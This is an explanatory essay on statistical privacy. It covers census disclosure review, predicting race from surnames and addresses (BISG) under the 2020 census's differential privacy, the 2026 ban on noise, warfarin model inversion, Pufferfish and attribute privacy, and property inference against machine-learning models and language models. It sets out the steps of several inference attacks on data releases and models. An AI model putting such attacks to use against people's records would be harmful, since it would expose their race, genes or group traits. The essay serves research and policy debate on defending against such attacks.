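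A review also cannot control data that is already public, because anyone can use the figures on the website without explaining why. Sending people there avoids the question of purpose. The rule could have stopped the unpublished block maps of 1942 only if the reviewer had been willing to refuse the army. Dedrick was following Capt's instructions, and an associate director would have answered to Capt too. El-Badry and Swanson therefore want to move the Bureau out of the executive branch and put it under a permanent, non-political panel similar to the Federal Reserve Board. That would make it harder for a president or a director to push a request through, although Congress could still change the law.

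Publicity might help to enforce such a review. According to the Census Bureau's *Custom Tabulations* page, last revised in May 2026, the Bureau will publish who ordered a custom table and what the table contains. In 2002 such a notice could have alerted Arab American groups almost two years before EPIC obtained the documents. Special tables also need approval from the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, but according to the Census Bureau's *Protecting Confidentiality*, the board's task is to protect the data that individuals and businesses provide. It could do this and still approve an accurate map of where a minority lives.

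### Civil rights and public services

Refusing to make such tables would also harm the groups they describe. Seltzer and Anderson note that advocates for some vulnerable groups are among the strongest supporters of detailed census categories, because programmes to redress discrimination need evidence of it. Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) lists voting rights, equal employment and health disparities among the uses of race and ethnicity data. A lawyer challenging a voting map needs to know where minority voters live, and the army wanted the same information about Japanese Americans.

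In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, sharpened this conflict by banning noise from the Bureau's statistics. The ban covers both swapping and differential privacy, which the Bureau had used for the detailed tables of the 2020 census. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, explains that the Bureau must now prefer "coarsening", which includes rounding numbers and merging areas. Rounding 300 to the nearest ten would not have hindered the army. Merging tracts into whole cities would have, but it would also leave tribal communities and rural districts with little information about themselves. In North Carolina, where Quinterno works, 59 percent of incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents.

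If the Bureau instead kept publishing small-area figures without noise, isolated families would lose the protection that noise can give them. Georgetown CCF quotes the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, as objecting that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. The noise does protect that information about individuals, but if the census asked about citizenship, the noise would not stop anyone from mapping neighbourhoods with many non-citizens.

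Seltzer and Anderson write that the "ultimate safeguard" is not to collect the data. Dutch authorities removed religion from their census and population register soon after the Second World War, and a French law of 1978 restricted the storage of data on racial origins. In August 2026, according to Georgetown CCF, the US administration was circulating a proposal to remove questions on race and ethnicity from the main census form. Without those questions, a future army could not use that census to map a racial minority, but people who suspected that a voting map discriminated against them would lose some of the evidence they need to prove it.

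## Predicting race from names and the 2020 US census

Neighbourhood tables, which show how many people of each race live in each area, can also help someone estimate a particular person's race. They combine the table with a list of names and addresses, such as a voter roll, usually by a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). In 2021, BISG became the subject of a dispute about what privacy means, after a group of political scientists and statisticians found that differential privacy in the new census tables hardly reduced its accuracy.

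### From a surname to a probability

BISG begins with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group. The Census Bureau publishes these shares. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who wrote about the dispute on a statistics blog, describes a list of 151,671 surnames that each occurred at least 100 times in the 2000 census. BISG then updates the shares according to where the person lives, using Bayes' rule:

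P(race | surname, block) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(block | race).

The last factor is the share of a racial group that lives in that census block. The analyst multiplies the two factors for each race and rescales the results to add up to 1. This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

In an invented state of 10 million people, 1 million belong to group A. One voter there has a surname shared by many people, 40 percent of whom belong to group A, and she lives in a block with 50 members of the group and 50 other people. One in 20,000 members of the group lives in that block, compared with one in 180,000 of everyone else, so a member is nine times as likely to live there. Her surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60 that she belongs to group A. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 360 to 60, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. If her block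 had 10 members of group A and 90 others, the same mix as the whole state, her address would add no information and the estimate would stay at 40 percent.

Her own census answer has almost no effect on this estimate, which comes almost entirely from her surname and the other 99 residents. If she belongs to group A, leaving her out of the census would lower the table's count of that group from 50 to 49 and the estimate from 85.7 percent to 85.5 percent.

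### The noise in the 2020 census

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because of a different threat, the *reconstruction attack*. Its published tables describe the same people many times over, by age, sex, race and block, so an attacker can treat each number as an equation and search for a set of individual records that satisfies all of them. The attacker then matches the records to names in a commercial database. The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables, which it had protected by swapping households. According to Hullman, it correctly recovered race and other details for 17 percent of the population, or 58 percent when it used names and addresses as good as its own.

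For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a new *Disclosure Avoidance System*. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census* (2023) calls its central procedure the TopDown algorithm. It has two main steps:

1. Add random noise to the counts in each table, at every level from the whole country down to the block.
2. Adjust the noisy counts so that none is negative, the tables agree with one another, and each state's total population is exact.

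Before the final release, the Bureau ran trial versions of the system on the 2010 census and asked the public for comments. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared these trial data with the original tables. The population of an average voting precinct changed by 18 people, or about 1 percent, at ε = 12.2 and by 33 at ε = 4.5. They blamed most of the systematic error on the second step, which tended to make mixed areas look less mixed than they were. Partly in response to their comments, the Bureau revised this step and raised ε to 19.61 for the final redistricting data.

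These errors matter more for some uses than others. States must draw electoral districts with nearly equal populations, and most balance congressional districts to within one person. Swapping left each block's total population unchanged, but the new system altered it. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes confidentiality as an important but not overriding aim of census tables, because small local governments have no other reliable source of data.

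### The test on North Carolina voters

North Carolina records the race that voters report when they register, so researchers can check BISG's predictions against the voters' own answers. Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million voters in the state's February 2021 file. Its predictions were about equally accurate with the original 2010 census tables and with versions that used differential privacy. Hullman reports that with full names and the original tables, the method usually gave members of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than non-members. In randomly chosen pairs of one member and one non-member, it did so 90 to 95 percent of the time for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and 70 percent of the time for voters in the "other" category.

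In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) measured how much the census tables contribute to the predictions, which that comparison does not show. They predicted each voter's race from names alone, then added the tables protected at ε = 19.61. They assigned each voter the most probable race and counted the mistakes.

| Names used | Error rate without the protected tables | Error rate with them | Largest change in probability for one voter |
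|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | 40.9 percent | 15.5 percent | 797-fold |
| First and last | 27.5 percent | 12.4 percent | 970-fold |
| First, middle and last | 19.0 percent | 10.2 percent | 1,078-fold |

In a file of 5.8 million voters, using the protected tables would correct the predicted race of about 1.5 million people if the analyst had only last names, and about 500,000 with full names. The predictions made without the tables already used the Bureau's list of surnames by race, so these gains understate how much the Bureau's publications help.

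The last column shows the largest factor by which the tables changed the estimated probability of a voter's true race. The tables could raise or lower this probability, so a large factor does not always mean that they exposed someone. On average, the factor was about 2 for White voters, 14 for Asian voters and 21.5 for voters in the "other" category. Most voters are White, so a guess of "White" is often right even without the tables, which leaves less room for change.

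Hullman points out that the original 2010 tables already contained swapped households, so the test did not compare the new system with completely unprotected data. She adds that the name statistics came partly from voter files in southern states, and the method may do worse in places with a different population. She also could not tell whether the researchers had excluded the voters' own 2010 records from the tables, but that probably matters little because one person's answer hardly changes the result.

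### Whether a smaller ε would have helped

Kenny and colleagues interpret ε as a limit on how far a release can change a reader's belief about someone. At ε = 19.61, the limit is a factor of e^19.61, or over 328 million. This guarantee would allow a reader to go from giving some fact about a person a one-in-a-billion chance to giving it a chance of about one in three. Kenny and colleagues quote a 2022 report that the Bureau commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON found that the guarantees at this level "provide little guaranteed uncertainty".

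The noise in a single count is larger than the total ε suggests, because the Bureau divides its ε among many tables and levels of geography. Laplace noise on a block count that received one-fiftieth of the total would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 people. The factor of 328 million is a worst-case limit and does not describe what a typical attacker could learn, but it is so large that the formal guarantee gives almost no assurance about the worst case.

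The trial data give some evidence of what a smaller ε would do. Lowering ε from 19.61 to 4.5 makes the guarantee far stronger, reducing the factor from 328 million to 90. Hullman reports that it made the predictions only slightly less accurate, mostly for the "other" category. At ε = 12.2, the predictions were slightly more accurate than with the original tables. Kenny and colleagues suggested that the noise might have happened to match population changes since 2010 or the mix of people who register to vote.

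The invented block shows why the predictions changed so little. With the same one-fiftieth share of a total ε of 4.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 16. If it made the block appear to have 34 members of group A and 66 others, the estimated probability that the voter belongs to group A would fall from 86 to 76 percent, and the method would still assign her to that group. The noise changes her predicted race only if it pushes this probability below that of another group.

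Kenny and colleagues' lowest setting was 4.5, so their results do not show how accuracy would fall at an ε of 1 or less. Enough noise would make the block counts useless, but an analyst could use larger areas. If the voter lived in a tract of 4,000 people, half of them in group A, and each of the tract's two counts had an ε of only 0.01, typical errors would leave the estimate for her between about 84 and 87 percent. A very small ε would therefore hide differences between blocks within a tract. Predictions would get worse where those differences are large but remain good in large segregated areas.

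The predictions would comply with differential privacy at any ε, however much they changed a reader's beliefs, so the value of ε does not explain why the large changes in the table are allowed. Kenny and colleagues say that ε limits exactly these changes and that 19.61 is loose enough to allow them. But, as with the smokers' diagnoses, that limit holds only for a reader who considers people's answers independent, and BISG treats the race of a person's neighbours as evidence about that person.

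### Two meanings of disclosure

An early version of Kenny and colleagues' paper concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection. In June 2021 Mark Bun, Cynthia Dwork and eight other researchers replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that this was a serious mistake. They compared BISG to the discovery that smoking causes cancer, and wrote that anyone who counts such an inference as a violation would have to "define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that a BISG prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity. The prediction for a person can change when she moves across the country or changes her name, even though her ethnicity has not. They saw the North Carolina result as a success because it showed that analysts could still learn population patterns from the protected tables.

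Kenny and colleagues later acknowledged that some of their early language had been too strong, and agreed that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy. But they argued that the public and the courts may care instead about the *absolute disclosure risk*, which is the probability that someone can correctly infer a fact about a person from the release and whatever else they know. The *relative disclosure risk* is the factor by which the release changed that probability. For the voter in the example, the absolute risk is 86 percent if she belongs to group A, and the relative risk is 2.1.

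They also pointed out that the Bureau itself had presented the new system as a way to protect people's self-reported race. The JASON report, as they quote it, supports their emphasis. Finding out that a person is in the census tells nobody anything, because the census is supposed to include everyone. JASON therefore advised the Bureau to focus on inferential disclosure risk, meaning whether its tables let someone infer a person's characteristics more accurately and confidently than they could without the tables.

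JASON's test is very close to Dalenius's, which no useful release can meet in general. The Bureau could still measure the absolute risk and decide how much to accept, as Kenny and colleagues want.

The reply is right that BISG differs from a reconstruction attack. Suppose a Black woman with a surname common among White people lives in an almost entirely White block. BISG will probably predict that she is White. A reconstruction attack could recover her actual answer, because it searches for records that fit the tables exactly, including the unusual ones. Differential privacy at a small enough ε protects people like her, whose answers differ from what their names and addresses suggest, but it does much less for people who resemble their neighbours. Swapping is also most likely to affect people who stand out in their blocks.

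Even that protection has less value if the information is available elsewhere. Kenny and colleagues note that the self-reported race of about 40 million people is public in the voter files of six southern states. The Bureau still has a legal duty to keep census answers confidential. Hullman, who supports the new system, accepts the technical distinction but doubts that it will persuade the public. The Bureau's supporters have to argue that an attack that correctly identifies the race of 17 to 58 percent of people justifies a major change, while a method that does so for about 90 percent of voters is not evidence of how well the new system protects them.

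Much of this dispute is about which events the word "privacy" should cover. Bun, Dwork and their co-signers have a strong case there, since a definition that forbids accurate inference would also forbid most statistics. But calling BISG a fact about a population describes its table better than its use, because an analyst who applies it to a voter roll gets a predicted race next to each person's name and address.

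A landlord could use BISG to turn away anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of belonging to group A. Out of every seven applicants like the voter in the example, about six belong to the group and one does not, but the landlord rejects all seven. The landlord doesn't need to know anyone's census answer to do this. Some philosophers call an interest in not being subject to such predictions "predictive privacy", but the refusal would harm the applicants however privacy is defined. Laws against housing discrimination address the refusal itself, whether the landlord used a census table, a photograph or a face-to-face meeting. Their weakness is that rejected applicants may never find out why they were rejected.

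### Voting rights and fair lending

The same predictions help people uncover discrimination. Under the US Supreme Court's 1986 decision in Thornburg v. Gingles, many voting-rights cases center on evidence that voters of different races support different candidates. Ballots are secret and most states do not record voters' race, so experts have used BISG to estimate it.

Predicting race from names played a key part in a case against the East Ramapo school district in New York. The whole district voted for every seat on the school board, and its members were all White, although 35 percent of eligible voters were Black or Hispanic, according to Hullman. A court found that the elections violated the Voting Rights Act, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling. The district then had to divide into separate areas for its elections.

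When Kenny and colleagues repeated the East Ramapo analysis with the trial data, they predicted fewer minority voters and produced fewer districts in which minorities formed a majority. The noise had little effect on accuracy across millions of voters, but could still affect a case that depended on a few blocks. It might therefore hinder a local voting-rights case but do little to stop a company from profiling a whole state. The evidence is mixed, though. Hullman cites a study by Aloni Cohen and colleagues, which found that another common technique, comparing election results with the racial make-up of precincts, still worked under the new system.

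Fair-lending regulators face a similar lack of data. US law generally prevents lenders from asking applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, so loan records usually do not show it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer credit, has used BISG to look for racial differences in what borrowers pay.

A regulator can compare interest rates by race without assigning each borrower to one race. It can count a borrower with an 86 percent probability of belonging to group A as 0.86 of a member and 0.14 of a non-member. Suppose 1,000 such borrowers pay an average interest rate of 7 percent, while another 1,000, each with a 10 percent probability, pay 6 percent. The weighted average is about 6.9 percent for group A and 6.1 percent for everyone else, a gap of about 0.8 points. If race alone determined the rates, the true gap would be about 1.3 points, because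 uncertainty about who belongs to the group shrinks the estimate. Less informative census tables would shrink it further and make discrimination harder to prove.

A lender could use the same probabilities to charge members of group A more. Unlike noise in the tables, rules on what lenders may do with a prediction can prohibit this use while allowing the other, but only if someone has the data and authority to enforce them.

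### Plans for the 2030 census

In 2025 the Census Bureau still planned to use formal privacy guarantees in the 2030 census. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* said the Bureau would choose among algorithms that provide these guarantees by adding noise to each block's total population. The Bureau had not yet decided how to protect people's characteristics.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order banning noise, which ended that plan. Under the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Census Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort, when coarsening them would be illegal or would make them much less accurate or useful. The ban also covers synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), according to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Bureau plans to release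 trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Tables it has already published will not change.

The order's main stated aim is accuracy, but critics dispute that it will achieve this. Desfontaines, who had also signed the 2021 reply, argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality. The Association of Public Data Users makes a similar case in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), saying that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding and that figures now published for communities may in future be available only for counties or states. Even some county figures could be hard to publish, since 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

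Coarser tables could weaken BISG more than the noise did. Rounding the invented block's counts to the nearest ten would leave them at 50 and 50. But if the Bureau published race only by county, and group A made up 15 percent of the voter's county, her estimate would fall from 86 to about 51 percent. The landlord would no longer turn her away, but a voting-rights expert would learn much less about who lives where. The government would keep the detailed records, and APDU objects that, in many cases, the executive branch will have data that the public and local officials cannot see.

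The census has asked about race since 1790, but in September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) formally proposed dropping the race and ethnicity questions, arguing that the count "should be colorblind". It published the proposal as a draft rule and took comments until October 13. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the rule would also exclude questions about sexual orientation, and that the Bureau suggested adding one about citizenship. According to Schneider (2026), the administration argues that demographic questions put people's privacy at risk and discourage them from responding.

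A reconstruction attack could not recover answers about race from a census that didn't ask for them. Dropping the question would affect BISG more slowly, because the 2020 tables, the surname lists and the southern voter files would all remain public. Kenny and colleagues used 2010 tables to predict the race of voters in a 2021 file, and were wrong only about 10 percent of the time when they had full names. In *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy* (2026), Graves and Santos, a former deputy commerce secretary and a former Census Bureau director, warn that the rule would make voting-rights laws harder to enforce. Schneider expects lawsuits, and a new administration could revoke the rule in January 2029, a little over a year before the count.

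## Predicting patients' genes from a drug-dosing model

Kenny and colleagues only tested census tables with an ε of 4.5 or higher, so their results don't show whether much more noise would stop people from predicting a private trait. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues tested values as low as 0.25 in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They took a model that suggests a drug dose based on a patient's genes and used it to predict patients' genes from their doses. They then simulated how patients would fare if the model contained enough noise to block these predictions.

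The drug, warfarin, prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, but one patient may need ten times as much as another. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over several weeks of blood tests. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54 percent of the variation in the dose patients need, so a model that includes them can suggest a better starting dose.

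An international consortium collected the genes, age, height, weight, race, medicines and final dose of patients at 21 sites in nine countries. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each characteristic by a fixed number and adds up the results, to 2,644 of these patients and set aside 853 for testing. The data were already public without names, and stood in for the private records used to build many similar models.

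### From dose to gene

A patient's VKORC1 genotype is one of three combinations: G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker in the study wants to know which one a particular patient has. They already know the patient's dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. They also know how common each characteristic is among patients and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack, called *model inversion*, has four steps:

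1. Enter the patient's known details into the model and try each genotype in turn.
2. Compare the dose that the model suggests with the dose the patient really takes.
3. Give each genotype a weight, which is higher if the genotype is common and if the two doses are close.
4. Choose the genotype with the highest weight.

If other details are missing, the attacker tries every possible value for them and adds up the weights.

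Suppose the model suggests 6 mg a day for a certain woman if she is G/G, 4.5 mg if she is A/G and 3 mg if she is A/A, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 mg. She takes 3 mg. If the three genotypes are equally common, their relative weights are about 0.14, 0.61 and 1, so the probability that she is A/A is 57 percent. (These doses are invented.)

In the real data, someone who always guessed the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right 36 percent of the time. Model inversion raised this to as much as 58 percent. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better. For CYP2C9, neither method beat guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75 percent of the time.

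### Enough noise to harm patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then built differentially private versions of the model in two ways. One method adds noise while fitting the regression. The other adds noise to the counts of patients with each combination of characteristics, generates artificial patients from the noisy counts, and fits an ordinary regression to them. The researchers made 100 private versions for each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

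With noise added to the regression, the attacker's predictions were only about 5 percentage points better than guessing at ε = 1, but almost as good as those from the unprotected model by ε = 20. At every ε, the attacker predicted VKORC1 more accurately from the noisy table than from the noisy regression, reaching up to about 63 percent accuracy. Two releases with the same ε can therefore reveal very different amounts about a gene.

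To measure how the privacy protection would affect patients, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial. Each simulated patient started on the standard fixed dose, a dose from the ordinary genetic model or a dose from a private one. The simulation then adjusted the dose after blood tests, as real doctors would. A separate model of the body's response to warfarin predicted how quickly the patient's blood would clot each day, and the researchers used these predictions to estimate the risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

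With the private models at an ε of 5 or less, patients' risk of dying was up to 1.26 times as high as with the fixed dose, which doesn't use genes and so reveals nothing about them. The private models lowered the risk of strokes and death only when ε was 20 or more, where they gave little protection against the attack. "We couldn't strike a balance", Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*.

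As in the smoking study, the effect of the noise depends on the size of the dataset. With a hundred times as many patients, a model trained at ε = 1 would help doctors choose better doses, but it would also help attackers predict patients' genes more accurately.

### McSherry's reply

Frank McSherry, one of the four researchers who introduced differential privacy, objected in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, that the model would reveal the same thing about people whose data it had never used. *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

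The study's figures largely support him. Model inversion was only about 3 points more accurate for the patients whose data went into the model than for the 853 others. The attacker gained 22 points over guessing, so about 19 of those would remain for a patient who had refused to take part. Differential privacy is meant to remove the other 3. When noise was added to the regression at ε = 1 or less, the attack worked no better on participants than on anyone else.

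Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, turn this objection into a general test. They measure how well an attacker can predict a trait for people outside the dataset, and count only an improvement on that as a leak. By this standard they call the 3 points negligible and the warfarin attack no vulnerability. That goes slightly too far, because the difference between participants and other patients persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the data in 100 other ways. But an attacker could hardly exploit the difference because, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) points out, measuring it requires already knowing who was in the data.

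Fredrikson and colleagues mainly compare the attacker's accuracy with and without the model. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises comparisons of this kind because they treat any discovery as a privacy violation. The comparison is a misleading measure of what differential privacy should prevent. It is still the relevant one for a patient who wants to keep her genotype secret, because someone who has her prescription can guess her genotype more accurately once the model is public. A hospital that told her a small ε protects her genotype would be promising more than differential privacy guarantees.

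Withdrawing one model would not help her much either. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had tried to predict warfarin doses from these genes, so an attacker could use another model. Keeping her prescription confidential would protect her more, since the attack requires her dose. VKORC1 mainly affects how people respond to warfarin, so this guess might do her little harm, but the same method could work for a gene linked to a serious disease.

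### A classifier built from noisy counts

Enough noise stopped the attack in the warfarin study, but Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, found that predictions could still be accurate at a very small ε in larger datasets with simpler patterns.

He used a *naive Bayes classifier*, which follows the same rule as the name-based predictions of race but with more clues. To predict a sensitive trait s from a person's other characteristics t₁, …, t_m, it picks the value of s that maximises

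P(s) × P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | s) × … × P(t_m | s).

All these probabilities come from counts, such as how many women in the data are managers. One person appears in at most m of the counts, so adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2 × m/ε to each count satisfies differential privacy. With five clues (m = 5) and ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 14 people, which makes little difference to a count in the hundreds or thousands.

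Cormode tried this on a survey of 30,718 adults and an internet survey of 10,108 people. The table shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and how many people's answers the classifier predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

| Survey | Trait to predict | Possible answers | Correct by guessing the most common | People with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
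| Adults | Occupation | 14 | 13 percent | A few hundred (about 1 percent) |
| Adults | Marital status | 7 | 45 percent | Over 8,000 (25 percent) |
| Internet | Occupation | 5 | 23 percent | About 1,700 (17 percent) |
| Internet | Household income | 9 | 18 percent | About 300 (3 percent) |

Up to 85 percent of the confident predictions were correct. Accuracy fell only gradually as Cormode added noise, and the classifier still had some success at ε = 0.01. Building and applying the classifier took at most about three seconds. It was about as accurate for people whose records Cormode had left out of the counts, the same pattern McSherry saw in the warfarin study.

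Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call this "non-independent reasoning" because it uses some people's records to learn about someone else's. Cormode accepts that his attack is consistent with differential privacy, but argues that an attacker who is confident of someone's secret does not care whether that person took part in the study. Most attackers could not afford to run a genetic study costing millions of dollars, but anyone can build a classifier from its published results.

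### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that no privacy definition, however strict, can rule out such predictions for every secret and every kind of data while still allowing useful releases.

The proof starts from the fact that a useful release must let readers usually tell apart at least two possible datasets. Suppose only these two datasets could have arisen, and Ann has a certain disease in only one of them. A reader who knows this can usually work out from the release whether she is ill. To protect her in every imaginable world, a release would have to look nearly the same for all datasets, and readers would learn nothing from it. Knowledge of how the data came about plays the same role here as the adversary's specially constructed hint did in Dwork and Naor's proof.

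Such knowledge can be ordinary. Suppose Ann lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so infectious that either everyone there has it or nobody does. If a health department publishes the number of cases in the household with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, a reader can guess that Ann is ill whenever the published number is above 5 and be right about 96 percent of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues note in their summary of the 2011 paper that a similar problem arises when an agency has already published exact statistics about the same data.

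To limit what readers learn about Ann's illness, the department has to take into account that her relatives' records also reveal it.

### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala went on to propose *Pufferfish privacy*, a definition that lets the data holder make such choices explicitly. The data holder has to specify three things:

- a list of possible secrets, such as "Ann is ill" and "Ann is healthy"
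- the pairs of secrets that a reader should not be able to tell apart
- a set of probability distributions, θ, that describe how the data might have come about.

A mechanism M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every such pair s and s′, every θ under which both are possible, and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(data) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) ∈ S | s′, θ].

These probabilities account for randomness in the data as well as the noise, unlike those in differential privacy. If a reader's beliefs match one of the listed distributions, the release can change their odds between s and s′ by at most a factor of e^ε. If the secrets are individual records and all the distributions treat people as independent, the definition reduces to differential privacy.

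Pufferfish works well for Ann's household. If the department lists the distribution in which the whole family falls ill together, the noise must hide a difference of ten cases instead of one. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 cases, which hides whether the family was ill but hardly affects a city's total.

The warfarin model is a harder case. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the attacker wants:

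P(A/A | dose) / P(G/G | dose) = [P(dose | A/A) / P(dose | G/G)] × [P(A/A) / P(G/G)].

The first ratio on the right measures how strongly the dose depends on the gene. If it equals 1 for every dose, the attacker learns nothing from a patient's dose, but then the gene is useless for choosing a dose. In the invented example, a dose of 3 mg is 7.4 times as likely for an A/A patient as for a G/G patient. To limit this factor to e^0.1, or about 1.1, for the woman who takes 3 mg, the data holder would have to reduce the difference between the model's suggestions for the two genotypes from 3 mg to at most about 0.7 mg.

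Doctors and attackers use the same relationship between genes and dose in opposite directions, so no privacy definition can hide it from attackers and preserve it for doctors if both can use the model. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly. Their attack needs the model's outputs but not its weights, so a hospital would have to limit who can run the model, for example by allowing only a patient's own doctor to use it. Restricting access avoids the medical harm of heavy noise, but it works only if the hospital's security holds and nobody publishes a similar model.

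### Hiding a property of a whole dataset

A data holder may want to hide a fact about an entire dataset, such as the share of its patients who are A/A. *Attribute privacy*, which Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings proposed in 2020, adapts Pufferfish for this purpose. One version protects a property of the dataset, and another protects a property of the population it was drawn from.

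Suppose a hospital publishes the average warfarin dose of 1,000 patients and wants to hide whether 20 or 60 percent of them have the A/A genotype. If A/A patients take 3 mg on average and everyone else takes 5 mg, the average is 4.6 mg in the first case and 3.8 mg in the second. Differential privacy at ε = 1, with doses capped at 15 mg, needs noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 mg, so anyone could tell the two cases apart. Attribute privacy, which would hide the 0.8 mg difference, needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 mg at the same ε. With a million patients, differential privacy would need a thousand times less noise, but attribute privacy would need the same amount.

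How much extra noise the hospital must add depends on how closely the published figure is related to the secret. If height were unrelated to VKORC1, the hospital could publish the patients' average height with almost no extra noise and still hide the share of A/A patients.

Attribute privacy would also not stop the attack on an individual's gene. Even if nobody could tell how many A/A patients were in the training data, the model would still output lower doses for them, and an attacker could still work backwards from a dose to a patient's gene.

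### Learning about the data from the model

In *distribution inference*, also called property inference, an observer learns a property of the training data from a trained model. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes the original form as a test between two possibilities, such as whether a group makes up 30 or 60 percent of the data. In a variant, the observer tests only whether the group is present.

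*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients in the training data may come mostly from intensive care, where they tend to be older and sicker, or mostly from the emergency department. An insurer that can query the model could compare its accuracy across ages and races to work out which group most of the training patients came from. The insurer might then discriminate against people treated there.

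*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes two main ways to carry out such an attack on a language model. An attacker can prompt the model to produce many texts, label each one and calculate the share with the property. If a model trained on patients' messages writes 2,000 new ones and 1,200 appear to come from women, the attacker estimates that women wrote 60 percent of the originals. The sampling error is only about 1 point, although the model may not reproduce the original proportions exactly. Alternatively, the attacker can train "shadow models" on datasets with known proportions, observe how their behaviour varies, and use this to estimate the proportion in the real model's training data.

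Adding noise to protect individual records does little to prevent this kind of prediction, because the noise may average out over a large enough batch, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out.

Whether this is a privacy problem is again disputed. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that distribution inference carries no significant privacy risk, because it reveals nothing about a particular person. The paper makes an exception for joint training projects where a participant's data may cover only one or a few people. Even so, the hospital's patients could pay more for insurance because of what the insurer learned about them as a group.

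### Recent defences

*QuanText* (2026), which looks for ways to share text without revealing facts about the whole dataset, reports that older defences mostly protect classifiers and require developers to change how they train them. Other recent work adjusts a model after its main training. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* reports that further training for fairness makes such attacks less effective. This makes sense for the sepsis model, because the insurer relies on differences in accuracy between groups. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* concludes that alignment, further training to steer what a model writes, can protect language models.

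These defences could help a hospital or company hide who is in its data. But success against known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones, which was also the weakness of the older disclosure controls. A fairer sepsis model would still have to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so an insurer could still use its predictions.

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) accepts that no useful model can hide every property of its training data, but suggests that hiding particular secrets is more feasible because most are unrelated to the model's purpose. For example, a company may not want competitors to know that it mainly serves people on low incomes, and its customer-service model can answer questions well without revealing this.

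One defence it proposes is to leave out some of the data so that the rest matches publicly known proportions. Suppose 7,000 of a company's 10,000 customer chats come from people on low incomes, and the public would expect 30 percent. The company would have to discard about 5,700 of the 7,000, or 57 percent of its dataset. An attacker would then see only the expected proportion, but the model might serve low-income customers worse because it had learned from far fewer of their chats. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, would not require discarding data, but this protection may fail if the attacker knows the usual setting or has the model's weights.

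### Choosing the secret and the assumptions

Pufferfish and attribute privacy require someone to name the secret before the release, whereas differential privacy does not require anyone to predict which facts will become sensitive. A hospital that hides the share of A/A patients has made no guarantee about CYP2C9 or patients' incomes. If a later study links one of the published characteristics to a serious disease, the hospital cannot undo the release. Protecting more secrets usually requires more noise, which makes the model less useful.

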